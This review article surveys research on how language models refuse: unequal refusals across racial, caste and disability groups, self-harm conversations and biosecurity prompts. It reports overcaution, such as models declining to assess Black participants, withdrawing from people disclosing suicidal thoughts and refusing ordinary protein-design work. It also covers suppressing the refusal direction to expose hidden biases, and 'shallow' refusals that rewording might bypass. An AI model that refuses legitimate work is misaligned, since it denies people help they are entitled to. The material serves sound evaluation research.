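The score depended heavily on the task, so a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when it judged which of two situations was more plausible, but 0.87 when it completed sentences. GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern. It refused 22.9% of requests to choose between groups and made the stereotypical choice every time it did answer, but it scored only 0.57 when it completed sentences.

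The models also flattered privileged groups more readily than they insulted disadvantaged ones. On average they refused 8.7% of caste prompts with a negative description such as "polluted" and only 1.0% of those with a positive one such as "pure". For race the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Calling one caste pure implies that the others are less pure, so a model trained to refuse only insults can still produce stereotypes.

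### When the refusal is the unequal treatment

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured what a group loses when a model disregards what the group's members say. In their game, the model has to work out whether chips are coming from an urn of mostly red chips or one of mostly blue chips. Another participant reports the colour of a chip, perhaps wrongly, and the model rates that person's reliability from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 means the report provides no information, because the person is as likely to be wrong as right.

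The researchers ran 6,600 sessions in English with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, changing only the description of the participant. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model declined to assess a Black participant in 46% of sessions and a white participant in 9%. Declining meant setting the participant's reliability at 0.5. When models did make an assessment, they trusted Black participants slightly more than white participants.

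If a model declines in a share $\pi$ of sessions and gives an average reliability of $d$ in the rest, the participant's overall reliability is

$$(1 - \pi)\,d + \pi \times 0.5$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.72 for Black participants and 0.70 for white ones (these values are invented). With the decline rates above, the overall figures are $0.54 \times 0.72 + 0.46 \times 0.5 \approx 0.62$ and $0.91 \times 0.70 + 0.09 \times 0.5 \approx 0.68$, respectively. In an audit that discards refusals, the comparison would be between 0.72 and 0.70, so the model would appear to favour Black participants slightly, although it makes less use of what they report.

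The models' stated reasons depended on particular words. They cited race for "Black" but not for its Spanish translation "negro", and for "indígena" but never for "Indigenous". A list of protected groups wouldn't reveal this gap, because the same group is covered under one name but not another. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they declined. Feedback worked better than the warning. When the researchers told the models after each of twelve rounds whether the report was true, the racial gap in trust scores fell below 0.02 in four of five configurations.

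### Bias tests that pass refusals as clean

Many bias audits delete refusals before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what this leaves out by asking three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Some questions were about social situations, such as renting the person a room, and others were about practical decisions, such as housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. On the social questions, it refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans. On the practical questions, it refused 58 times for North Koreans and 33 times for Americans.

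The researchers then gave all 154 refusals to seven automated bias tests. The table shows how many each test flagged as biased or offensive.

| Test | Social questions (63 refusals) | Practical questions (91 refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon, a word list | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| HurtLex, a word list | 100% | 100% |
| toxic-bert, a toxicity classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4.3B as judge | 85.7% | 69.2% |
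| Gemma 3 1B as judge | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Mistral 7.2B as judge | 1.6% | 0% |

The high figures are misleading. HurtLex flagged every refusal because its list includes the word "can", which the software extracted from "can't". The two Gemma judges flagged most answers of any kind. The Llama and Mistral judges did distinguish between answers, but they usually rated refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer. On the social questions, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as often when they were included.

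A more accurate judge wouldn't solve this, because it reads one answer at a time and the inequality only appears when many answers are compared. Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers the model does give. Their example is complicated by sanctions, which may make a model cautious about North Korea. It also comes from a single small model, so it shows that these tests can miss unequal refusals but doesn't show how common such refusals are.

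### The same insult with a different target

Openly hateful requests raise the opposite concern, because the model should refuse them whoever the target is. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 requests for demeaning content with a blank for the target, and filled the blank with each of 41 groups. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Since only the target changes, other differences in wording can't explain the results, whereas they might when comparing prompts about surveillance with prompts about human trafficking.

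On average across the models, refusals by nationality were most common for Mexicans and least common for Americans, Canadians and French people. One model refused to produce stereotypes about Mexicans and then listed some about the French. By gender, the models refused most often for transgender men and women and least often for men and women, though GPT-4o alone showed no statistically significant difference between genders. By religion, they refused most often for Jews and least often for Taoists.

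Combining identities often made refusal more likely. When a request about a nationality or religion also specified transgender people, the refusal rate was usually well above the rate for that nationality or religion alone. The models therefore seem to react to who the target is as well as to what the request says about them. Some of this difference might be defensible, because an insult can do more damage to a persecuted group. But the study didn't measure the severity of the answers, and a request for a hateful essay is still harmful when it targets a less persecuted group, such as Canadians.

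### Is disability less well protected?

Khorramrouz and Levy's 41 groups don't include disabled people. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* does include them, using ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 toxic and benign statements about 13 groups. To allow for some groups having more toxic prompts than others, the audit recalculates each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mixture:

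$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refuse} \mid C) = \sum_{t} P(\text{refuse} \mid C, t)\,P(t)$$

Here $C$ is the group, $t$ is either toxic or benign, and $P(t)$ is the share of each type in the whole collection. Suppose a model refuses 20% of toxic prompts and 4% of benign ones, regardless of group. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic, its raw refusal rate is $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 4 = 15.2\%$. For a group with 30% toxic prompts, the raw rate is 8.8%. If half the whole collection is toxic, both adjusted rates are 12%, and the apparent difference in protection disappears.

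The adjustment was small. For Llama-3-8B, the raw rate was 1.16 percentage points too high for physical disability and 0.96 points too low for women. The audit's appendix describes a positive gap as over-protection, but the formula measures only the effect of the mixture.

Models protect prominent groups more strongly, but they do so partly by refusing harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused a message whose writer expressed pride in being Jewish.

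The weakest protection was in Airavata, a small Indian model, which complied harmfully with 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities. Its next-worst group was Native Americans, at 5.66%. Airavata also refused half of ToxiGen's benign prompts, so general caution didn't help. Across the audit's models, how often a model refused benign prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it complied with harmful ones.

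The audit concludes that attacks on disabled people get past safety training more often than attacks on racial and religious groups. It argues that the training data is to blame, because models from many developers share the pattern. That data may concentrate on the most publicly visible kinds of hate. However, the audit's figures show the pattern clearly only in Airavata. The last column below is a simple average of the published rates for the other models.

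| Target of the prompt | Harmful compliance, Airavata | Average of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disability | 8.99% | 0.36% |
| Physical disability | 3.95% | 0.28% |
| Women | 4.58% | 0.47% |
| Chinese people | 2.96% | 0.43% |
| Jewish people | 3.69% | 0.39% |
| Muslims | 3.95% | 0.24% |

Outside Airavata, the models complied with attacks on women, Chinese people and Jewish people slightly more often than with attacks on disabled people. These differences are uncertain because the audit's two judge models often differed on which responses counted as harmful compliance. The overall rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The training data may still have a gap, but the evidence for one is weaker than the 8.99% figure suggests.

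Kumar and colleagues provide some independent support. Their "health" category includes mental illness, chronic illness and physical disability. The seven models refused only 6.9% of its prompts, the lowest rate of nine kinds of bias, and their average stereotype score was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for race and 0.58 for religion. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers pay most attention to kinds of bias with many benchmarks. They counted seven benchmarks for race, two for health and one for caste, which had a stereotype score of 0.73. Across all nine kinds, the correlation between the number of benchmarks and the stereotype score is about −0.54, which fits their suggestion, but with only nine points it could easily be chance.

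### Preferences behind a refusal

When a model refuses, none of these tests can show whether it has lost a stereotype or only stopped expressing it. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (Lu and Rimsky, 2024) found that gender bias persisted in Llama 2 7B Chat after safety training, while the model refused prompts about race and religion.

In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) looked for biases that a model's refusals conceal. They wrote 4,800 questions that ask a model which of ten groups best fits a role. The roles are positive (e.g. a strong job candidate), negative (e.g. a healthcare scammer) or neutral (e.g. a person who drinks water). They averaged the model's activations for these questions and measured the cosine similarity between that average and the refusal direction, which they had built from general harmful and harmless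 prompts without social bias. In Llama 2 7B, the new questions were closer to the refusal direction than questions from existing bias benchmarks. Those benchmarks may therefore miss biases that show up only on questions the model would refuse.

The researchers suppressed refusals in ten open models to see the preferences behind the refusals. Qwen-14B gave usable answers to 12.85% of the questions before this change and 94.33% after it. Its answers linked Muslims with terrorism and overweight people with most of the negative roles. Llama-3.1-8B chose "Black" about 56% of the time when asked which prisoner was most likely to reoffend, compared with the 10% expected from an even split between ten groups.

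Suppressing refusals might itself have distorted the answers. Himelstein and colleagues checked this with BBQ, a standard test of stereotyping, and found that most bias scores hardly changed. But the refusal rate on ambiguous BBQ questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so the check covers few of the questions the model would normally refuse.

They also looked for the preferences in the activations of the unmodified model. They combined questions that Llama 2 7B had refused with answers it favoured once refusals were suppressed, and with answers it didn't favour. The activations for the favoured and other answers formed separate clusters, which suggests that the model distinguishes between them even when it would refuse to choose. Some of this separation may come from the names of the groups, though, because a few groups probably make up most of the favoured answers.

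An even split is also a questionable standard. Every model departed from it significantly, and a model that must name one of ten groups may prefer some names for reasons unrelated to prejudice. But if a model chooses a group far more often for crimes than for a neutral role such as drinking water, a general preference for that group's name can't explain the difference.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reports a similar finding about politics. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training and found that a direction representing partisanship survived, but training had mostly cut its connection to the model's output. Tam suggests that the same may be true of other values, which would make neutral behaviour more fragile than it looks.

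### When the model doesn't notice race

Training can also make a stereotype harder for the model to detect. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta released after post-training. In the explicit prompts, the model had to say how far it agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". In the implicit prompts, it had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

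| Prompts | Base model | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the biased statement | 49.6% | 8.13% | About 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training made the model look much less biased on direct questions but more biased on implicit prompts. When those prompts used racially suggestive names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the share of biased responses fell to 38.5%. The researchers therefore suspected that the model was reading "black" and "white" as colours, so nothing in the prompt triggered its caution about race.

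They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in an implicit prompt and copied them into a separate question, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. They then measured how the copied activations changed the probability of each answer:

$$\text{race-blind score} = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

For example, if the copied activation raises the probability of "colour" by 0.12 and lowers that of "race" by 0.07, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the activation represents colour more than race. The post-trained model scored 0.188 on the implicit prompts, almost the same as its score on prompts explicitly about colours (0.189). It scored −0.345 with names. The base model scored −0.022 on the implicit prompts, so it represented both meanings about equally.

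Making the model more aware of race reduced the bias. When the researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with those from a phrase that was clearly about race, the biased share of implicit answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms reduced it to 42.4%. The model's explicit bias also fell. After fine-tuning of every layer, however, the model failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of the BBQ questions, up from 0.7%.

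This is the most direct evidence that a bias can come from a failure of recognition, and such a failure would be hard to find by counting refusals. The word-pairing prompts contain no contempt, so they might not activate even a strong hate signal like the one in Park and colleagues' experiments. But the last step of the explanation is untested, because Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether representing race activates the model's refusal or harm signals. Some of the 91.4% may also reflect the symbolism of black as a colour, which the researchers count as bias because a reader could reasonably take it as racial. The internal result covers two words in one model family.

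### Masked bias or thin training?

Evidence from the internals of small open models gives some support to both masked bias and poor recognition, which call for different repairs. Himelstein and colleagues' results fit masked bias, where the model recognises a sensitive question and refuses it but keeps the preference. Training on more examples of refusal would leave that preference in place, and it could still affect a task that doesn't look like a bias test. Sun and colleagues' results fit poor recognition. Training on examples in which race is present but unstated could help, as their fine-tuning did.

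Neither result shows that the original safety training included little about stereotyping, because neither study examined the training data. Llama 3's post-training may have contained many examples about race and still taught the model to be careful only when race was obvious. Arnold and colleagues found that models react to "Black" but not to "negro", which suggests that those models learned a similarly narrow lesson.

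The evidence is thinner still for disability, where the behavioural results suggest there may be a gap. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) found separate SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B for autism, psychosis, depression and chronic illness. The model evidently has these concepts, but how the features affect its answers is much less clear. Switching off disability features one at a time increased stereotyping on average in Llama with one set of SAEs, reduced it in Gemma, and barely changed it with two other sets. They also found that probes could read stereotype information best in the middle layers, whereas the model's answer depended most on the last ones. A clear disability signal in the middle layers may therefore have little effect on the answer.

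A cleaner test would name disabled people as the target in Khorramrouz and Levy's 800 requests and compare the harm and refusal signals with those for other targets. Only the target would change, so the comparison could show whether any gap lies in recognising the insult or in refusing to write it.

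## How well is self-harm covered?

Some messages about self-harm ask for the means to do it, and a model should decline those requests. Others come from people who say they are thinking about suicide, and the model should take the danger seriously, keep them talking and help them reach other people. A refusal rate counts refusals of both kinds of message, so it can rise because the model is turning away more people who need help.

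Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests for means of self-harm and 100 disclosures of distress. The model declines 95 of the requests and 60 of the disclosures, so its refusal rate is $(95 + 60)/200 = 77.5\%$. If the developer then trains it to decline every disclosure, the rate rises to 97.5%, but 40 more people in distress get no help.

A chatbot that withdraws when someone discloses suicidal thoughts may do harm by discouraging them from seeking help again. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite clinical research showing that asking people about suicide doesn't give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. The strong refusals on suicide and self-harm in DUAL-Bench are therefore poor evidence of good coverage. OpenAI scores self-harm intent and self-harm instructions separately. On intent,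 GPT-5 improved from 87.4% to 93.3% between its August and October 2025 versions.

### Chatbots and clinicians

McBain and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' answers with clinical judgment. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves, and the researchers sorted the questions into five risk levels. They then asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 responses in total.

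None of the chatbots directly answered the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. But ChatGPT also directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, as PsyPost reported, while Gemini answered only 25% of the very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT also tended to avoid therapeutic questions, even low-risk ones about finding support, according to 404 Media. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of this research, found the same pattern across four studies, with chatbots mostly agreeing with clinicians at the extremes and failing at intermediate risk. In one of the studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, regardless of how acute the case was. All these models are now old, but testing them by risk level shows differences that a single refusal rate hides.

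Judd and colleagues studied conversations rather than single questions. They wrote statements for five fictional clients, who each revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message. The order differed for each client. Forty-three therapists and trainees reworded the statements, sent them to the open model OLMo-2-32b and recorded whether each of its 829 replies named the risk, showed concern, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited further conversation.

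As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. The study covers only one model, OLMo, but its training data is public, so researchers could check it for examples of continuing such a conversation. Other models have shown a similar weakness. In a 2025 test of six models described in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open.

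### Engaging with a disclosure is not enough

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and how well they do it. They gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit support forum, 1,500 posts from the self-harm detection dataset SH-Detection, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm.

Each model answered every post under four conditions: no extra help, labels describing the post's content, guidance developed with clinicians, and both the labels and the guidance. The guidance distinguishes three levels of concern. At the crisis level, the reply should say plainly that the writer may be in danger, acknowledge their distress, and direct them to emergency services, a crisis line and a trusted person. It should leave out general advice and coping exercises, and end by asking whether the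 writer is safe. At the elevated level, the reply should check on the person's safety and may suggest a simple coping step. At the standard level, it should help with what the person asked and not raise suicide unless the post calls for it.

GPT-5 nano counted a reply as a refusal if the model said it couldn't help, only referred the person elsewhere, or offered only generic sympathy. It also checked each reply for 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of danger or giving inaccurate information. The table shows results for four of the models on the Reddit posts. "Flagged" means the reply had at least one of the 29 faults.

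| Model | Refused, no extra help | Flagged, no extra help | Flagged, labels only | Flagged, guidance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

MedGemma, a medical model, almost never refused but had the most flagged replies of all eight models. Gemini refused about as rarely but had the fewest flagged replies. So a low refusal rate is as uninformative as a high one. Most flagged replies missed signs of danger or failed to respond to them.

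When the prompt included labels, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but more of its replies were faulty. Goel and colleagues conclude that telling a model about the risk doesn't reliably make its replies safer. However, the same prompt also told the model not to mention the labels explicitly. A model that followed this instruction cautiously might avoid naming suicide at all, and the judge could then flag its reply for missing the danger.

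The guidance significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and in all 24 when the models also had the labels. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because several of the judge's criteria are also in the guidance. The results still show that even small models can produce much better replies without retraining.

### Does a general refusal mechanism drive the replies?

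Goel and colleagues also tested whether models refuse these disclosures through the same internal mechanism as harmful requests. They built a refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They then measured how strongly each disclosure activated that direction just before the model replied.

Only Phi-4-mini and Llama refused often enough for a thorough test. In 73% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, a disclosure that the model explicitly refused scored higher along the direction than one it engaged with. In gpt-oss-20b, the direction predicted refusals no better than chance on one dataset, though that test included only 20 refusals.

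Suppressing the refusal signal showed that it helps cause refusals in Phi and Llama. The table gives results for Reddit posts that each model had originally refused and an equal number that it had engaged with. The refusal rates in the first row are below 50% because the models didn't refuse all the same posts again when the researchers generated new replies.

| Condition | Phi refused | Phi named the risk | Phi flagged | Llama refused | Llama named the risk | Llama flagged |
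|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Refusal signal suppressed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Labels and guidance | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Labels and guidance, refusal signal partly restored | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 100% | 2.1% |

Suppression made both models refuse less often, but it didn't lead to appropriate engagement. They named the risk of suicide less often, and many more of their replies had faults. Across the three datasets, flagged replies increased in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the other. Suppressing a random direction had little effect on refusals, so general disruption of the model can't explain the drop.

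In Phi, the signal accounts for only some kinds of refusal. Suppressing it cut explicit refusals of the Reddit posts from 19.7% to 0.5%, but replies that didn't respond to what the person had written, and only referred them elsewhere or offered generic sympathy, rose slightly, from 15.6% to 18.1%.

Clinician guidance also weakened the refusal signal, but it improved the replies in some other way. When the researchers restored the part of the signal that guidance had removed, Phi refused more often, yet only 3.7% of its replies were flagged. Restoring it did not affect Llama's refusals.

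Goel and colleagues measured the signal at the last token before the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that token track whether the model will refuse more closely than whether it represents the request as harmful. A high score there can mean that the model is about to refuse for any reason, so these results don't show that the models misclassify a person in distress as someone making a harmful request.

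### Recognising a crisis and giving incomplete help

Stronger models also recognise crises better than they respond to them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Three judge models decided whether the final reply in each conversation met that conversation's own weighted criteria, about ten on average.

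The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Models did well when they only had to avoid doing something wrong. The median scores were 98.2% for not moralising and 94.5% for not giving harmful content, but 70.3% for directing the person to suitable help and only 46.0% for de-escalation. Longer replies tended to score higher, and adjusting for length would move Muse Spark from first to seventh.

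In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for connecting the person with help. But in a sample of 200 such conversations, the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5%, so most failures were incomplete or generic guidance.

The models often didn't treat the missing steps as important. Rein and colleagues gave 22 of the models their own reply and another that met a criterion theirs had failed. For 85% of the criteria, by weight, the model could identify the better reply when given the criterion, but didn't prefer that reply without it. More training in recognising crises would probably not fix this.

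One commercial model returned no text in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a poorly targeted safety filter. A refusal benchmark would count all of these empty responses as successes.

The opposite error is also common. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reported that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the person's distress should have been apparent. In some replies, the model urged the person to seek support but also wrote the note, so checking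 for a crisis-line number isn't enough.

### Long conversations

Developers' own tests suggest that single messages are easier for models to handle than ongoing conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic published results for several Claude models tested without a system prompt. The last column below shows how often each model recovered when continuing real conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly.

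| Model | Single message with clear risk | Several turns | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models perform almost identically on single messages but very differently in conversations. The much newer Claude Fable 5.1 also did far worse in long conversations about self-harm than on single requests.

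OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, an updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policy 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI also reports over 95% reliability in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a reply counts as a failure is sometimes a matter of opinion.

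Danger can also emerge over several messages that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training for such cases and short safety notes that carry relevant context from one conversation to the next. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

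### Measuring recognition, severity and the reply

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends testing for both harmful answers and needless refusals, grouping cases by severity, and scoring each aspect of a reply separately. An interpretability audit of self-harm coverage would need to make similar distinctions.

Whether a model recognises self-harm is the easiest part of coverage to measure. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on four small models using posts from SH-Detection and the X dataset. The best probe for each model scored a self-harm post above a non-self-harm post 92% to 97% of the time on SH-Detection, but only 70% to 82% of the time on the X dataset. The probes often missed figurative language and wrongly flagged posts by mental health advocates. An auditor who relied on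 them could conclude that a model doesn't recognise distress when the probe is just weak.

Severity is harder to measure because these probes learned only whether a post concerns self-harm, so they can't distinguish a passing thought from immediate danger. An auditor also needs to separate the danger of a request from the danger the person is in, since someone in crisis may ask a question that is harmless in itself. McBain and colleagues' clinicians rated only the danger of the request.

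Gemini's results in Goel and colleagues' study suggest that judging severity matters. When Gemini had the guidance but chose the level of concern itself, 16.5% of its replies to the X posts were flagged, almost the same as without guidance. When the prompt stated the level, the share fell to 2.1%. Gemini may have underestimated the danger, although some of the posts may have been figurative. Researchers could ask clinicians to rank disclosures by severity, then check whether a model's internal score rises with the ranking.

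An auditor can't judge the quality of a reply from activations on the prompt alone, because the model hasn't written the reply yet. Knowing what remains active behind a refusal, such as the slight excess of words about self-directed harm in Yang and colleagues' previously exposed models, doesn't help much either. Someone still has to grade the replies, so an internal audit saves much less work than it otherwise would. Internal measurements could help explain a poor reply, by showing whether the model failed to detect the danger or detected it and responded badly.

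That would be especially useful in long conversations, where an auditor could track the recognition signal from turn to turn and see whether it fades before the replies get worse. But the auditor would need reliable human labels for each turn to compare against. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label safety turn by turn, but abandoned the measurement because agreement was only about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the final replies was 0.64.

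## How well is biological risk covered?

The idea of safety coverage is hard to apply to biology. Developers guard against biological misuse more closely than most harms, so any gaps are unlikely to come from neglect. But the danger in a biological request may be in an attached file instead of the user's words, and legitimate research often sounds dangerous. One recent benchmark includes a request for help producing a protein from a sequence in a data file, and only analysing the sequence reveals that the protein is a toxin. Another request asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which is normal work on antivenoms. A model that judges by vocabulary will tend to help with the first request and refuse the second.

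### Refusing dangerous biology and answering the rest

In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio sorted 542 prompts by how dangerous an answer would be. It considers 249 too dangerous to answer for anyone and 149 suitable only for verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to sensitive subjects. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the two dangerous sets ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model refused even half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest answer rate was 75%.

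SecureBio also found large gaps between topics within biology. Scores can change within months. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on the dangerous sets rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter around the model, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that the model Beam refused 64.6% of the same dangerous prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 models.

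*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found much more over-refusal. The researchers wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set requests the same kind of protein-design work on different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one that is a toxin or comes from a more tightly regulated organism. They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models. To measure how well a model distinguishes levels of risk, they subtracted its refusal rate on the ordinary proteins from its rate on the riskiest ones. The table shows this difference, known as Youden's J, in percentage points.

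| Model | Refused, ordinary proteins | Refused, riskiest proteins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often overall but hardly distinguished between the proteins. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every prompt about the riskiest proteins, so the additional refusals from Opus 4.7 were mostly of ordinary research. Refusing far more often for riskier proteins doesn't prove that a model refuses the right prompts, because even the riskiest prompts keep a legitimate research context. The researchers therefore added 15 plainly harmful prompts. Grok and all four Claude models refused them every time, while Mistral Large 3 refused once in 75 attempts.

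The two benchmarks probably give different results on over-refusal because their harmless prompts differ. SecureBio's are mostly scientific questions, while Weidener and colleagues asked for design work. In the latter benchmark, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of an ordinary protein and 83.6% of requests to design an ordinary enzyme.

Nearly all the Claude refusals cited safety policy in a few standard forms, which suggests that a filter around the model issued many of them. Such a filter can block a request before the model processes it, so an auditor who reads only the model's activations can't explain those refusals.

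### Refusal depth

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) is the most direct attempt yet to audit a single harm category with SAEs. DeLeeuw built the tool during a weekend hackathon, mostly on a laptop graphics card, and calls the evidence preliminary. The tool measures refusal depth, which is how well a model's internal features match its refusal. In a deep refusal, features associated with refusing are active and features associated with hazards are suppressed, whereas in a shallow one the hazard features stay active while the model declines. A small change in wording or format might be enough to make a model that refuses shallowly comply.

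The tool describes each response with two lists of five numbers. The first, $s$, records how far a panel of judges considers the response a refusal, compliance, partial compliance, hedging or evasion. The second, $f$, records the activity of five groups of SAE features while the model writes: biological content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and deception. A matrix $T$ translates the judges' label into the pattern of features that should accompany it. The divergence score compares that expected pattern with the real one:

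$$D(s, f) = 1 - \cos(f,\; T^{\top} s)$$

For example, with only the refusal and hazard groups, the expected pattern for a refusal could be $(1, 0)$. If the measured activity is $(0.9, 0.1)$, the cosine is 0.99 and $D$ is about 0.01, so the refusal counts as deep. If the activity is $(0.4, 0.6)$, the cosine is 0.55 and $D$ is 0.45, which suggests a shallow refusal.

DeLeeuw calculated $D$ for two small Google models. For Gemma 2 2B, the main analysis used an existing general-purpose SAE. Gemma 4 E2B had no such SAE, so DeLeeuw trained one with 6,144 features on about 5,000 benign biology documents and 22 prompts from the study's own test set. The part of the training meant to push risky and benign text towards different features stopped working before the end, and DeLeeuw warns that this SAE isn't a validated hazard detector. Two other biology SAEs, both for Gemma 2, appear only in intermediate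 experiments, and only one of them kept risky and benign text apart.

DeLeeuw filled the five groups with the features whose activity differed most between high-risk and low-risk prompts. Many of the top features responded to general technical or governance vocabulary.

### Five models and 75 prompts

The test set has 23 benign prompts, 30 dual-use ones and 22 that DeLeeuw calls hazard-adjacent. Three models without SAEs also received these prompts. Llama 3.2 1B refused 30% of the benign prompts and 91% of the hazard-adjacent ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini each refused 95% of the hazard-adjacent prompts, but also 83% and 87% of the benign ones, respectively. Gemma 2 refused nothing and hedged on every hazard-adjacent prompt.

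A model may be right to answer the hazard-adjacent prompts. DeLeeuw kept them mild enough for a university lecture, and one, for example, is about how the traits of airborne pathogens affect public-health planning.

The hedging occurred largely because some prompts were worded like category labels. When DeLeeuw gave Gemma 2 another 300 prompts that stated the request explicitly, the model always either answered or refused.

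| Explicit prompts, 100 of each | Refused | Refused with hazard features active | Answered | Answered with refusal features active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 16 | 5 | 84 | 82 |
| Dual-use | 24 | 19 | 76 | 76 |
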